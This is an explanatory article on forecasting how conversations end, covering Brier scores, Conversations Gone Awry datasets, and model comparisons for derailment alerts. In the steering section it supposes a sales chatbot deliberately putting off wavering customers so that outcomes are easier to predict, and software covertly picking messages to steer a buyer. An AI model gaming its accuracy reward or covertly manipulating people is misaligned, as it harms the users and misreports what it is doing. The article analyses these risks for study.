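# Forecasting how a conversation will turn out, and whether the forecast changes it

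## What a conversation forecast is, and three ways it can change the outcome

A conversation forecast is the probability, given the turns so far, that a named outcome will occur by the end of the conversation. The outcome may be a personal attack, a deal, a donation or a changed mind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read an unfinished exchange and estimate this probability, and researchers test them by comparing their forecasts with how recorded conversations ended. Live conversations add a difficulty because the people talking may see the forecast, or a program may act on it, and then the ending is partly a result of the forecast.

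Conversation forecasting is older than language models. *Thin slices of negotiation*, published in 2007 by Curhan, Pentland and colleagues, used software to analyze the first five minutes of 46 simulated job negotiations. Features of the speech in those minutes, such as how much each side talked, accounted for 30 percent of the variance in the candidate's final points and 27 percent of the variance in the recruiter's.

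### The task

Suppose Dana is selling a used bicycle online for $200, and Lee writes to ask if it is still available. The named outcome is that they agree on a price. After this first message, a forecaster puts the probability at 0.40, roughly the share of such enquiries that end in a sale. Dana replies that the bicycle is available and that two other people are coming to see it on Saturday, and the forecast rises to 0.45. Lee offers $120, and the forecast drops to 0.30. Dana calls the offer insulting but says $170 would be acceptable, and the forecast rises to 0.35. Then Lee asks whether the lock is included. People tend to ask that when they are leaning towards buying, so the forecast jumps to 0.65, although nobody has agreed to anything yet.

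Each forecast uses only the messages up to the point when it is made. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, write this as P(event | conversation(t)), the probability of the event given everything the participants have said up to time t, and they require a new forecast after every message. Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, use a simpler version in which they cut each conversation at a random turn and ask for one forecast there. They either ask a language model whether the outcome will occur and read off the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next word, or ask the model to write a probability.

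A forecast depends as much on the outcome it names as on the conversation. Dana's word "insulting" makes a sale slightly less likely and probably makes a personal attack more likely, so after reading the same message, one forecaster can reasonably lower the probability of a sale while another raises the probability of an attack.

Someone also has to decide whether a probability of, say, 0.65 is high enough to act on. This decision, the trigger, depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A private note to one participant might be worth sending at 0.5, while locking the whole discussion would need a much higher probability. According to *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), earlier systems for forecasting personal attacks treated the forecast and the decision as one step, raising an alert whenever the probability crossed a fixed threshold. A live forecaster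 also doesn't know how many messages remain, so waiting for more evidence may mean waiting too long.

Most of the work has tried to forecast hostility, agreement or persuasion, and different people have a use for each. The Wikipedia moderators interviewed in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (Schluger, Chang and colleagues, 2022) already step into some discussions early to keep them on track, and a forecast could help them find the ones worth watching. Participants might want a forecast too. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) presents ConvoWizard, a browser extension that warns people on the debate forum ChangeMyView when their discussion is at risk of turning uncivil. Chatbot developers usually want to forecast failure. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) estimates after each turn the probability that a customer-support,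 appointment-booking or fundraising dialogue will fail, and trains a separate policy to decide when to raise the alarm.

Mediators also have an interest in forecasts, though the closest available system doesn't quite make them. In an experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), a small language model read a dispute between a buyer and a seller and rated, from one to ten, whether a mediator should step in. If the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote a message. The small model rated the need to intervene without predicting an outcome, so nobody can check its rating against how the dispute ended, as they could with a forecast that the buyer would walk away.

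### Scoring the forecasts

A single forecast is hard to judge as right or wrong. Sicilia and colleagues give the example of two Wikipedia editors arguing over whether a section of an article is too detailed. GPT-4 put the chance of a personal attack at 25 percent, and the open model Llama-2 70B put it at 60 percent. The argument did end in conflict. This somewhat favors Llama, but events with a 25 percent chance still happen one time in four, so it takes many conversations to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

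Suppose three forecasters each predict the outcomes of ten bicycle negotiations, five of which end in a sale. Constant gives every negotiation a 0.5 probability of a sale. Graded gives 0.8 to five negotiations, four of which end in a sale, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which does. Blunt sorts the negotiations as Graded does but gives 1 to the first group and 0 to the second.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases it gives probability p, the outcome occurs in a share p. Graded is calibrated because a sale followed in four in five of the conversations it gave 0.8 and one in five of those it gave 0.2. Blunt is not calibrated, because it gave five conversations a probability of 1 and only four ended in a sale.

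The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting the outcome as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Eight of Graded's forecasts missed by 0.2, which adds 0.04 each, and two missed by 0.8, adding 0.64 each. The total is 1.6, so the mean over ten forecasts is 0.16.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | Brier skill score |
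|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 for all ten | yes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Graded | 0.8 for five, 0.2 for five | yes | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Blunt | 1 for five, 0 for five | no | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Constant is calibrated too, since half of the negotiations it gave 0.5 ended in a sale, but calibration is not a sufficient test on its own. A moderator with ten open discussions and ten forecasts of 0.5 cannot tell from them which to read first. Sicilia and colleagues note that such a forecast "rarely captures the true outcome probability" of a particular conversation. It lacks sharpness, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes as the concentration of a forecast on some outcomes rather than others. The paper says a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

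The last column of the table gives the Brier skill score, which measures how much better a forecaster does than a reference, usually a constant forecast of the average. The score is 1 − BS/BS_ref, where BS is the forecaster's Brier score and BS_ref is the reference's. Graded scores 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. A perfect forecaster scores 1, Constant scores 0 by definition, and a forecaster who does worse than Constant gets a negative score.

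The comparison goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), the paper that gave the Brier score its name. It used ten rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast was 0.3, which would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, which gives a skill score of about 0.55. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are double the modern ones, but the doubling cancels in the skill score.

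A Brier score is easy to misread without the reference. Graded's 0.16 is respectable when half of all negotiations succeed, but it would be very poor if only one in ten did, because forecasting 0.1 every time would score 0.09. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B forecast, partway through ChangeMyView discussions, whether the person who started the discussion would acknowledge a change of mind. Using a small amount of data to rescale the model's forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.238 and the skill score from −0.350 to −0.030. The skill score was still negative, which means the rescaled forecasts did slightly worse than the reference.

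There is one more property to want from a score, which is that it shouldn't tempt anyone to report something other than what they think. Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", and the remedy is a proper scoring rule: a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. If it is best *only* then, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score is strictly proper, and a few lines of algebra show why. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one it reports. The outcome occurs with probability q and costs (1 − p)²; otherwise the cost is p². The expected score is

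q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster that believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9, and 0.30 if it reports 1. Lower is better, so it does best by reporting what it believes. If the score were instead the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which looks just as natural, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1, so it would do better by exaggerating.

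Skill scores aren't proper in general, because dividing a proper score by a reference score can make it improper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. For the Brier skill score, though, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. It is still safer to train or pay a forecaster on the Brier score and use the skill score only to describe the result.

The algebra treats q as fixed, whatever p the forecaster picks. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. That assumption is safe for rain but can easily fail for a conversation.

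### Steering

Steering is a change in the outcome caused by making, showing, rewarding or using the forecast. Identifying such a change requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the natural comparison is a sealed forecast. For example, a program might read Dana and Lee's messages, write down 0.65 and lock the number away until the conversation is over. That forecast can be accurate or inaccurate, but it cannot steer because nobody sees it and nothing depends on it. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made much the same distinction in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events.

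Researchers can't detect steering in a single conversation, because that conversation happens only once, either with the forecast in play or without it. They can estimate it by comparing large groups of conversations. For example, a study could randomly assign 2,000 negotiations to two equal groups, one with sealed forecasts and one in which buyers see the forecast. If 500 negotiations in the first group and 580 in the second end in a sale, the best estimate of the steering is eight percentage points.

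Measuring accuracy can't replace that comparison. Suppose a discussion has an even chance of ending in a personal attack, and both participants see a warning that puts the chance at 0.9. They become defensive and one of them lashes out, so the forecast's squared error is only 0.01. If a moderator had instead read the warning and calmed things down, the squared error would have been 0.81, even though the forecast had been useful.

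Other authors use "steering" differently. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use it only for predicting well by moving people toward behavior that is easier to predict, which they contrast with predicting well by *learning* existing patterns. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses "conversational steering" for the way a chatbot's suggestions shape what users go on to write, which doesn't require a forecast.

The simplest of the three ways a forecast can change a conversation's outcome is that someone sees it. This case falls under the theory of performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as the study of situations where making a prediction can change reality. A randomized experiment with ConvoWizard provides some direct evidence from conversations. Users who saw a warning spent 9 percent longer on their replies than in a control condition without warnings, and they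 tended to edit their drafts in ways that lowered the estimated risk. Chang and colleagues call the effects small, and changes to drafts don't show that fewer discussions ended badly.

Forecasting can change the outcome in a second way when the forecaster is rewarded for accuracy on outcomes it can affect, even if nobody else sees the forecast. For example, a sales chatbot rewarded for predicting whether customers will buy has a reason to put off a wavering customer, because a lost sale is easy to predict. The forecaster can also influence the outcome by announcing its forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast influences its outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

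Finally, a speaker can use forecasts to choose the next message. The assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond and revises the draft before sending it, though so far only with a simulated user. It predicts only the user's next response, but a program could also forecast the ending. It could write several possible replies to Lee, forecast the chance of a sale after each and send the one with the highest chance. The purpose of such a forecast is to steer the conversation, and whether anyone should object depends on whose goal the named outcome serves. Lee might welcome help in reaching a fair price but be much less happy to learn that Dana's software had picked each message for its effect on him.

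More than one of these routes can operate in the same product. Hiding the forecast from the participants blocks the first route, but does little about the second if the forecaster also takes part in the conversation. It may make the third worse, because Lee then cannot know that anyone is forecasting him.

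## The recorded conversations used for testing, and what their labels mean

A forecast cannot change a recorded conversation, so recordings are convenient for testing accuracy. But someone chose which conversations to include and what counted as an attack or a changed mind, and those choices affect what a good score means.

### Discussions that turn hostile

Researchers mainly test forecasts of derailment, where a civil discussion ends in a personal attack, on a family of datasets called Conversations Gone Awry. Zhang, Chang and colleagues built the first in their 2018 paper of the same name, using Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. For example, two discussions about the article on the Dyatlov Pass incident begin with civil disagreement, but one ends with an editor asking another, "What the hell is wrong with you?"

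Only about 1 percent of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so the researchers found candidates with software that scores each comment for toxicity. They picked conversations in which a comment scored at least 0.6 after a run of comments that all scored below 0.4. Three crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, then judged whether the last comment was a personal attack on someone else in the conversation. The researchers kept only the 14 percent of candidates for which all three said yes. Other crowdworkers checked the earlier comments, and the researchers threw out conversations that had turned rude before the attack.

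Finally, they paired each remaining conversation with one that stayed civil on the same talk page. Without the pairing, a forecaster could score well just by learning that fights are more common in conversations about religion and politics. The final dataset had 1,270 conversations, half of which ended in an attack.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, used the same procedure to enlarge the Wikipedia set to 4,188 conversations, mostly by adding longer ones. They also built a second set of 6,842 conversations from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. They didn't need crowdworkers for this set, because a conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment under the forum's Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users." Each derailed conversation is again paired with a civil one, here of similar length and from the discussion of the same post.

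Tran and colleagues later extended the ChangeMyView set to 2022. They left out conversations with comments deleted for other reasons, since the remaining text is no longer what the participants saw. They report 19,578 conversations in this version, while Kim and colleagues report 20,576. The release in ConvoKit, the toolkit that distributes the data, matches the first figure and contains 116,793 comments.

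### Changed minds, donations, deals and verdicts

ChangeMyView also supplies the best-known labels for persuasion. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they answer it with the symbol Δ, a "delta", and explain what changed. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected 20,626 of these discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, containing more than 1.2 million posts and replies. They counted only deltas from the person who started the discussion, and most discussions ended without one. Because a delta answers a particular reply, the data show which of several arguments against the same opinion succeeded.

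Six more collections cover donations, negotiations and formal decisions. This table lists the outcomes and average lengths that Sicilia and colleagues used for their forecasting tests.

| Collection | Conversation | Outcome to forecast | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuasionForGood | One crowdworker asks another to give to charity | A donation | 20.6 |
| Craigslist bargaining | Crowdworkers play buyer and seller | The buyer gets the best deal | 9.8 |
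| CaSiNo | Two "campsite neighbors" divide food, water and firewood | Both are happy | 11.4 |
| Deal or No Deal | Two crowdworkers divide a set of items | They reach a deal | 5.0 |
| Wikipedia deletion debates | Editors discuss whether to delete an article | The article is deleted | 8.6 |
| US Supreme Court arguments | Lawyers answer questions from the justices | The side that brought the appeal wins | 218 |

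These outcomes differ in how much they matter to the people talking. A donation in PersuasionForGood comes out of the donor's pay for the task, so the label records real money given up. In the Craigslist data, the participants don't actually buy or sell anything. Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023), in *Language of Bargaining*, also point out that the Craigslist and Deal or No Deal negotiations were written. Their own spoken negotiations had more than four times as many turns as the Craigslist ones.

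CaSiNo has 1,030 dialogues, while there are almost 400,000 deletion debates, which Wikipedia editors held between 2005 and 2018. The court cases are unusual because the justices decide the outcome after the conversation ends. They also have written briefs, which a forecaster reading only the transcript doesn't see.

All of these collections except Craigslist and Deal or No Deal come with ConvoKit, an open-source Python toolkit from Cornell University. ConvoKit represents them in the same format, as conversations made up of comments with labels attached, so a researcher can run the same program on Wikipedia disputes and campsite negotiations with few changes. It also includes tools for detecting politeness strategies and forecasting derailment, and the common test procedure that Tran and colleagues used to compare 13 models. Users can also load their own conversations.

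### What a 70 percent accurate alert is worth

Half of the conversations in each Conversations Gone Awry dataset derail, but derailment is much rarer on a real forum. Gemma2 9B, the most accurate model in Tran and colleagues' comparison, classified 71 percent of conversations correctly on the balanced ChangeMyView data. It raised an alert in 76.1 percent of the conversations that derailed and in 34.2 percent of those that stayed civil, which is its false positive rate. If a moderator used it on a forum where 5 percent of threads derail, and these rates held, about 10 percent of its alerts would be correct.

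Out of 1,000 threads on this forum, 50 derail and 950 stay civil. The model raises about 0.761 × 50 = 38 correct alerts and 0.342 × 950 = 325 false ones. Only 38 of the 363 alerts, or about 10 percent, are right. This share is the alert's precision, and the general formula is

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F),

where b is the share of threads that derail, R is the share of those that the model catches and F is the false positive rate. With b = 0.5, the same model has a precision of 69 percent.

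People do somewhat better. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time and decide when to raise an alert. In the second round, the volunteers caught 55.6 percent of derailments, with a false positive rate of 15.6 percent. If 5 percent of threads derailed, about 16 percent of the volunteers' alerts would be right. This estimate is rough because each volunteer judged only ten conversations per round. For half of Gemma's alerts to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall to 4 percent with no increase in missed attacks.

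An alert that is right one time in ten can still help a moderator choose which threads to read, though it would be a poor reason to lock one. By reading the 363 flagged threads, the moderator would see three quarters of the derailments and skip almost two thirds of the forum's threads.

The real figures could be better or worse than this. The civil conversations in the test come from the same posts as the hostile ones, which probably makes the two harder to tell apart than randomly chosen threads. Tran and colleagues also chose the alert threshold that maximized accuracy on balanced data. A stricter threshold would suit a forum where attacks are rare, but would miss more of the attacks. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil did not settle whether that would be acceptable in practice.

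The probabilities also need adjusting. Suppose a forecaster is calibrated on the balanced data and gives a thread a 0.7 chance of derailing, which is odds of 7 to 3. The balanced data has one civil thread for every one that derails, but the forum has 19. The odds therefore shrink by a factor of 19, to 7 to 57, which is a probability of about 0.11. This assumes that threads that derail look the same on the forum as in the dataset, and that civil threads do too. One of the prompts in Sicilia and colleagues' tests included the statement that conversations of this type end in a personal attack about half the time. That was true of the dataset, but on a live forum the same prompt would give the model a starting estimate that is far too high.

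### Judgements behind the labels

A removed comment is one that a moderator saw and judged to be rude. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that some conversations in their data may contain toxic comments that moderators didn't flag. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to forecast whether ChangeMyView's moderators will remove a comment, which is related to hostility but not the same. A good argument for using this label is that the forecasts are supposed to help moderators, and crowdworkers may not object to the same things. But the same predicted probability would mean something different on a forum with looser rules.

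The Wikipedia labels are stricter and leave out many borderline conversations, so a forecaster tested on this data faces fewer of them than a moderator would. If two crowdworkers saw an attack and the third saw only bluntness, the conversation was left out of the hostile half. An attack in polite language might never have reached the crowdworkers, because the software had to score it as toxic first.

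The filtering also removes conversations that recover from rudeness. Suppose one editor calls another's edit idiotic, apologizes two comments later, and they finish the article together. That conversation doesn't end in an attack, so it can't be in the hostile half, and its rude comment keeps it out of the civil half. Kim and colleagues consider the Wikipedia set less realistic for this reason and use ChangeMyView for their main tests. Each ChangeMyView conversation also has only one label, although Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil note that conversations sometimes recover after an attack.

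Deltas, by contrast, probably miss many of the changes of mind they are meant to record. Freeborn and colleagues note that only the original poster's delta counts and that smaller changes of mind often go unmarked. The label is also the same whether the poster abandoned their opinion or only qualified it. And because posters have chosen to have their views challenged, the share who change their minds is weak evidence of how often arguments change minds elsewhere.

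A language model's training data may also include the test conversations, in which case the model might recall how a conversation ended instead of forecasting it. Freeborn and colleagues, for example, used Llama 3 models, released in 2024, to forecast the outcomes of public threads from 2013 to 2015. For hostile threads, a copy of the page might even include the moderator's removal notice, which reveals the label. Memorization can't have helped their models much, since even the rescaled forecasts did slightly worse than the reference forecast, but it could inflate the scores of other models on other datasets. The cleanest check is to use conversations that took place after a model's training data ends, but the enlarged ChangeMyView set stops in 2022.

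### What a log cannot show

The most serious limit of this data is that a log contains only the replies people actually made, and better labels would not change that. In the bicycle negotiation, for example, Dana called Lee's offer of $120 insulting. With logs of enough similar negotiations, researchers can check whether forecasts made after such a message are accurate, but they can't tell whether Lee would have been more likely to buy if Dana had answered politely.

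Comparing Dana with politer sellers doesn't settle the question, since they may have been polite because they received better offers. The Wikipedia data have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that discussions that opened with hedged remarks, such as "it seems" or "I don't think", were more likely to stay civil than those that opened with forceful questions. Pairing discussions from the same talk page rules out some explanations based on topic, but not mood. An editor who is already angry is less likely to hedge and more likely to end up in a fight, so persuading angry editors to hedge might not prevent many fights.

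In another example, from ChangeMyView, Tan and colleagues found 129 cases in which a challenger replied six or more times in a back-and-forth with the original poster, and none earned a delta. People keep arguing when their first arguments have failed, so these exchanges may have been hopeless from the start, and the result doesn't show that the challengers failed because they replied too many times. Tan and colleagues make no causal claims for any of their findings, and Sicilia and colleagues say their forecasting task offers no clear way to separate causation from correlation.

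Moderators have also affected the recorded conversations. The Wikipedia set comes from *WikiConv* (2018), an archive of 91 million English Wikipedia conversations that includes comments editors later deleted. *WikiConv* shows that the community moderates toxic behavior more often than earlier estimates suggested.

A forecast learned from moderated conversations can mislead people who act on it. Suppose 40 of 100 equally tense threads would derail if left alone, but moderators calm 20 of those, so the log contains 20 attacks. A model trained on the log learns to forecast a 20% chance of an attack in each such thread, which is accurate as long as the moderators keep doing what they did. If they stop intervening because the forecast is low, 40 of every 100 such threads will derail.

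If nobody in the recorded conversations saw a forecast, the data contain no examples of people reacting to one, so measuring the effect of warnings takes a randomized experiment.

Heddaya and colleagues ran an experiment on whether being able to talk helps people reach a deal. They randomly paired participants to negotiate the price of a house. Each participant negotiated twice, with different partners, once by speaking freely over an audio call and once by typing only numbers. About 97 percent of the spoken negotiations ended in agreement, compared with 90 percent of the typed ones, and the average price was almost identical, at just under $230,000. The same people negotiated both ways, so the difference in agreement can't be due to talkative people being more agreeable. But participants on the call could both use words and hear each other's voices, so the experiment can't separate the effects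 of the two. It also doesn't show which remarks helped, because the researchers didn't assign remarks at random.

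## Forecasting whether a discussion will turn hostile

After each comment, derailment forecasters estimate the probability of a personal attack later in the discussion, and most raise an alert as soon as that probability passes a threshold.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil give the example of two Wikipedia editors arguing about when a Belgian political crisis began. No single comment is openly offensive, but one editor keeps asking for a source, the other keeps dismissing the question, and the discussion ends in an attack. Suppose a model puts the chance of an attack at 0.25 after the first comment and at 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70 after the next three. With a threshold of 0.65, it raises an alert after the fourth comment. If the attack came in the seventh comment, the alert would have preceded it by three comments, a number called the alert's horizon.

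### From a "Yes" to an alert

To get a probability from a language model, Tran and colleagues show it the discussion so far and ask whether it will derail into a personal attack "now or at any point in the future". The answer has to start with "Yes" or "No". Before a language model writes a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for each word it could write next. Tran and colleagues take the scores for "Yes" and "No", ignore all the others, and compute

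p = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no).

If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5.

These scores become much more useful after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. The examples here are discussions whose endings are known. Training raises the score for "Yes" on discussions that ended in an attack and the score for "No" on the rest. Tran and colleagues trained on 60 percent of the discussions, used 20 percent to choose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, and tested on the remaining 20 percent.

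A discussion counts as flagged if the forecast probability of hostility passes the threshold even once, however low the later forecasts are. If the discussion stays civil, that flag is a false positive. Longer discussions therefore offer more chances for a false positive. A model with an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm after each comment would wrongly flag 41 percent of civil discussions with five comments.

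Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, consider this too sensitive to a single spike in the forecasts. They instead compare the average of all the forecasts made during a discussion with the threshold. This rewards models for being right throughout, but the average isn't complete until the discussion ends, and a moderator has to decide before then.

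### Thirteen models on one test

When Zhang and colleagues introduced the task in 2018, they forecast the outcome from the first comment and the first reply, using politeness cues such as hedges. Their forecast did not take later comments into account. A year later, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT, the first model to update its forecast after every comment.

CRAFT consists of two small neural networks and a classifier. One network turns each comment into a list of numbers, and the other combines these lists, in order, into a running summary of the discussion. The classifier turns the summary into a probability of an attack. A version trained only on the few thousand labeled discussions did no better than guessing, so the researchers first trained the networks to write the next reply, using a million unlabeled Wikipedia discussions, and then trained them to forecast attacks.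 CRAFT classified 66.5 percent of the Wikipedia discussions correctly, compared with about 59 percent for the 2018 method. More than half of its correct forecasts of an attack came at least three hours before the attack.

Later researchers switched to models already trained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT and, more recently, large language models. But they tested these models in incompatible ways, and some assumed that the forecaster knew how long the discussion would be. Tran and colleagues tested 13 models in the same way. The table shows results for eight of them on the enlarged ChangeMyView data. All figures except the horizon are in percent or percentage points.

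| Model | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Mean horizon (comments) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3 | 70.1 | 39.5 | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6 | 73.4 | 36.1 | 4.2 | +1.6 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9 | 73.7 | 36.0 | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 73.2 | 33.2 | 4.0 | +1.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5 | 78.4 | 37.5 | 4.1 | +2.0 |
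| Mistral 7B | 70.7 | 76.0 | 34.6 | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0 | 76.1 | 34.2 | 3.9 | +1.8 |

Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, also came first on the Wikipedia discussions, with 69.2 percent accuracy. It improved on CRAFT mostly by raising fewer false alarms. CRAFT caught more of the attacks but also flagged more than half of the civil discussions. Most of the improvement in accuracy came before large language models. DeBERTaV3-large, which is many times smaller than Gemma, was only 2.1 points less accurate.

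CRAFT's long horizon is not much of an advantage either, because a forecaster that raised an alert after the first comment of every discussion would have the longest possible horizon and be right half the time.

### Present tension and future attacks

The usual training method may explain some of the false alarms. Since each discussion has only one label, researchers train the model on a single snapshot containing every comment except the last. The model learns to predict whether the *next* comment is an attack. In the test, it has to forecast after every comment, when an attack may be four comments away or never come. Kim and colleagues argue that this training biases models toward detecting immediate tension and teaches them little about how discussions develop.

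It also leaves recoveries out of the model's training. Suppose two people get angry in their third and fourth comments, clear up a misunderstanding in the fifth and part on good terms. The training snapshot includes the reconciliation, so the model is never trained on the first four comments alone with the label "civil", and gets no example of a discussion that looked bad at that stage but turned out fine. Tran and colleagues call such stages "hard moments" and suspect that models overestimate the risk in them.

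As evidence, they report that when they trained each of their six best models five times, the best threshold was above 0.5 in 28 of the 30 cases and averaged 0.65. Without tuning the threshold, Gemma's accuracy fell from 71.0 to 67.4 percent.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can gain by waiting, so the high thresholds don't prove that the models overestimate risk. Suppose the forecast is 0.55, and the next comment will move it to either 0.9 or 0.2, with equal probability. An alert now would be right 55 percent of the time, while a decision made after that comment would be right 85 percent of the time, as long as the attack doesn't come first.

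In another experiment, they gave Gemma only the latest comment each time, and it still classified 68.7 percent of the discussions correctly. Guessing would get 50 percent, so Gemma was 18.7 points above chance, compared with 21 points when it also had the earlier comments. DeBERTaV3-large lost one point without the context. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had found something similar with CRAFT. Shuffling the comments in both training and testing lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points on Wikipedia and about 4 points on ChangeMyView. The models use the course of the discussion, but most of their accuracy seems to come from detecting heated comments.

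One remedy is to train on earlier snapshots too. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) did this with BERT in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*. They took up to three snapshots from the end of each discussion, each one comment shorter than the last, and labeled them all with the final outcome. They weighted the full snapshot three times as heavily as a shorter one because early comments may contain no sign of a coming attack.

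This worked well on Wikipedia. In the runs they examined, the share of correct alerts that came only one comment before the attack fell from 17.5 to 7.5 percent, while average accuracy fell only from 64.7 to 64.3 percent. On ChangeMyView, however, accuracy fell from 62.0 to 56.5 percent.

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard blame noisy data. Software found toxic language before the final comment in 31.9 percent of the ChangeMyView discussions, compared with 0.1 percent of the Wikipedia ones, and using several snapshots of a discussion multiplies any misleading examples. Their explanation is plausible, but some of the discussions they count as noise may really have recovered, and a forecaster ought to learn from those. They also chose the number of snapshots and the weights using only the Wikipedia data, so different settings might have done better on ChangeMyView.

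### Withdrawing an alert

Since one alert decides the score, a forecaster that later corrects itself doesn't improve its accuracy. Tran and colleagues illustrate this with a discussion about the value of intelligence. In the first comment, one person calls the other's premise "a non sequitur". The other calmly asks what that means, and the discussion stays civil. If two forecasters both raise an alert after the first comment, one might keep forecasting an attack until the end while the other drops back below the threshold after the calm reply. Both get a false positive, although the second would be much more useful to someone following the forecast live.

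Their recovery metric measures this difference:

recovery = (CR − IR) / N.

CR is the number of correct recoveries, which are civil discussions where the forecaster raised an alert but its forecast was below the threshold by the end. IR is the number of incorrect recoveries, where the same thing happened but the discussion then derailed. N is the number of discussions in the test. Gemma recovered correctly in 8.4 percent of discussions and incorrectly in 6.6 percent, for a score of +1.8 points. Mistral 7B scored +2.9, so Tran and colleagues suggest it may be a better choice than Gemma for tools that show people a live forecast.

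The metric equals the accuracy of the last forecast in each discussion minus the accuracy of the alerts. If only the last forecast counted, Gemma would be right 72.8 percent of the time and CRAFT 67.7 percent.

The score can also mislead, because a forecaster that never raised a false alarm would have none to withdraw and couldn't score above zero. CRAFT has the highest score in the table, but it also had the most false alarms to withdraw. The published rates imply that it withdrew 43 percent of them, while Gemma withdrew 49 percent of its own. Mistral's advantage over Gemma is better supported. It withdrew a similar share of its false alarms, 47 percent, but only 14 percent of its correct alerts, compared with Gemma's 17 percent.

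Context matters more for recovery than for accuracy. When Gemma was given only the latest comment, its recovery score fell from +1.8 to −4.7, meaning it withdrew more correct alerts than false ones. One polite comment is weak evidence that an argument is over, but a model given only that comment has nothing else to base its forecast on.

### Prompting without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs thousands of labeled discussions, which most communities don't have. In *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model can make this forecast from a prompt alone. After each comment, they asked models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer True or False on whether the discussion would turn hostile. They tried several prompts, some with no solved examples (zero-shot) and others with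 as many as 200, and reported the best one for each model.

On Wikipedia, GPT-4o's accuracy of 68.3 percent was close to the fine-tuned Gemma's 69.2 percent. On the original, smaller ChangeMyView set, the best prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 64.7 percent, well below Gemma's 71.9 percent.

Olpadkar and colleagues nevertheless report state-of-the-art performance, because they compare models mainly by F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of attacks caught):

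F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On balanced data, a forecaster can get a fairly high F1 despite raising too many alerts. Flagging every discussion gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. Llama 3.1 8B nearly did this on ChangeMyView. It flagged 99.4 percent of the discussions that derailed and classified only 51 percent of all discussions correctly, yet its F1 was 0.670, compared with 0.717 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

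The paper doesn't list false positive rates, but they can be calculated from accuracy and recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have flagged about 60 percent of the civil ChangeMyView discussions, and GPT-4o-mini, which gave the earliest warnings, about 81 percent. On a forum where 5 percent of threads derail, about 7 percent of Claude's alerts would be correct, compared with 10 percent of Gemma's.

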